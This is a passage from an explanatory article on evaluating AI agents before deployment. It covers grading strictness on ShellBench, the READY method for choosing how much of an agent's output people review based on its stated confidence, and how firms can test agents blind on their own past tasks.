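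These figures don't measure how often agents caused harm. One criterion required a plan to account for a school pickup, so an agent could fail by leaving it out. The AI judge may also have been too strict. In a sample, human graders agreed with 10 of the 17 safety failures it recorded and 81 of the 84 safety passes. The tasks were personal errands, so the rate for office work could be quite different.

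ShellBench also shows how strict grading can hide useful work. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported the choice. It picked the right restaurant on 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, mostly because it left out a required source. The missing source would matter to an auditor but may not matter to someone booking dinner.

### How READY chooses the amount of review

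If the agent gives some sign of which results are most likely to be wrong, a firm could have the expert review only those, instead of everything or nothing.

Ahuja measured how much review this could save on six document tasks from financial services, using four AI models. When the agent gave no confidence rating, a reviewer had to check everything. When the agent had to cite sources and state its confidence, the reviewer could check only 49% of the output and still keep errors within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. The answers were no more accurate, so the saving came from knowing which ones to check. But on summaries of real filings, the agents' confidence was almost useless for spotting errors.

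READY, a method from Scale AI published in September 2026, turns this idea into a formal test. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied it to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent has to read a patient's records and decide whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The method works like this:

1. The agent completes all the audits and states its confidence in each answer.
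2. The evaluators use half of the audits to choose a confidence threshold. The system accepts answers at or above it and sends the rest to a person. They choose the threshold that needs the least review while reaching the target reliability, plus a safety margin.
3. They fix the threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence estimate for its reliability is still above the target.

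If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *q* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the reliability of the agent and reviewer together is

R = cq + (1 − c)h

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more review.

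Testing on separate cases also kept GLM-5.2 from passing by mistake. The model seemed to reach 76.2% reliability with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify.

These results depend on an untested assumption that human review is right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if the figure were 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%. The target of 76% is also low for medical work. Chatrath and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were wrong. The method finds the cheapest way to meet a target, but the hospital still has to decide whether the target is high enough.

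### Testing an agent on a firm's own work

An employer can measure most of these quantities with tasks its staff have already finished. The sample should reflect the normal workload, including dull and badly worded requests. The agent should get the files the employee had at the time, but not later documents that contain the answer. As with READY, the employer can use some tasks to choose the instructions and level of review, and keep the rest for a final test.

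The people who normally approve the work should grade the agent's work mixed in with employees' work, without knowing who did which. Otherwise the firm will compare the agent with an imaginary employee who never makes mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people could answer, and individual people still got only 90.8% of the original questions right.

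One run per task is too few for work that the agent will repeat. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and setup that Ahuja tested, 57 passed a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy, consistency, sources and confidence. Small changes in wording are worth testing too. When one of the better models failed a group of four variants on *Humanity's First Exam*, it usually had trouble with just one of them, so testing a single variant would often have missed the problem.

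The number of test tasks needed depends on how much harm mistakes would do. If an agent passes 12 of 20 tasks, its true pass rate is probably between 36% and 81%, well above the 15% threshold in the first example. That is enough evidence to start using the agent where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot.

When mistakes are expensive, deployment requires much more evidence that reviewers will catch them. If an agent fails 16 of 100 tasks and reviewers catch all 16 failures, their true miss rate could still be 17%, because the sample is so small. Planting known errors in other work would give a better estimate without waiting for the agent to fail.

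A firm needs even more evidence to stop reviewing drafts altogether. In one of Lijo's examples, each undetected error loses the firm ten hours, and review is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The firm would need to check 352 drafts and find no defects to be 95% confident that the defect rate is that low.

The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness. A newer model isn't always better at the same work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% on ShellBench, while the older GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%, though the newer model did better at its highest effort setting. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically changed the score by 9.6 points, slightly more than changing the model did.

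Some changes don't require new runs. Chatrath and colleagues advise recalculating from the old results when only the cost of review or the target has changed, and regrading saved work when the standard has changed. If the firm keeps its tasks, grades and review times, it can also retest an agent it rejected earlier. A firm that turned down the best agent in January 2026 would have had good reason to try again by November.
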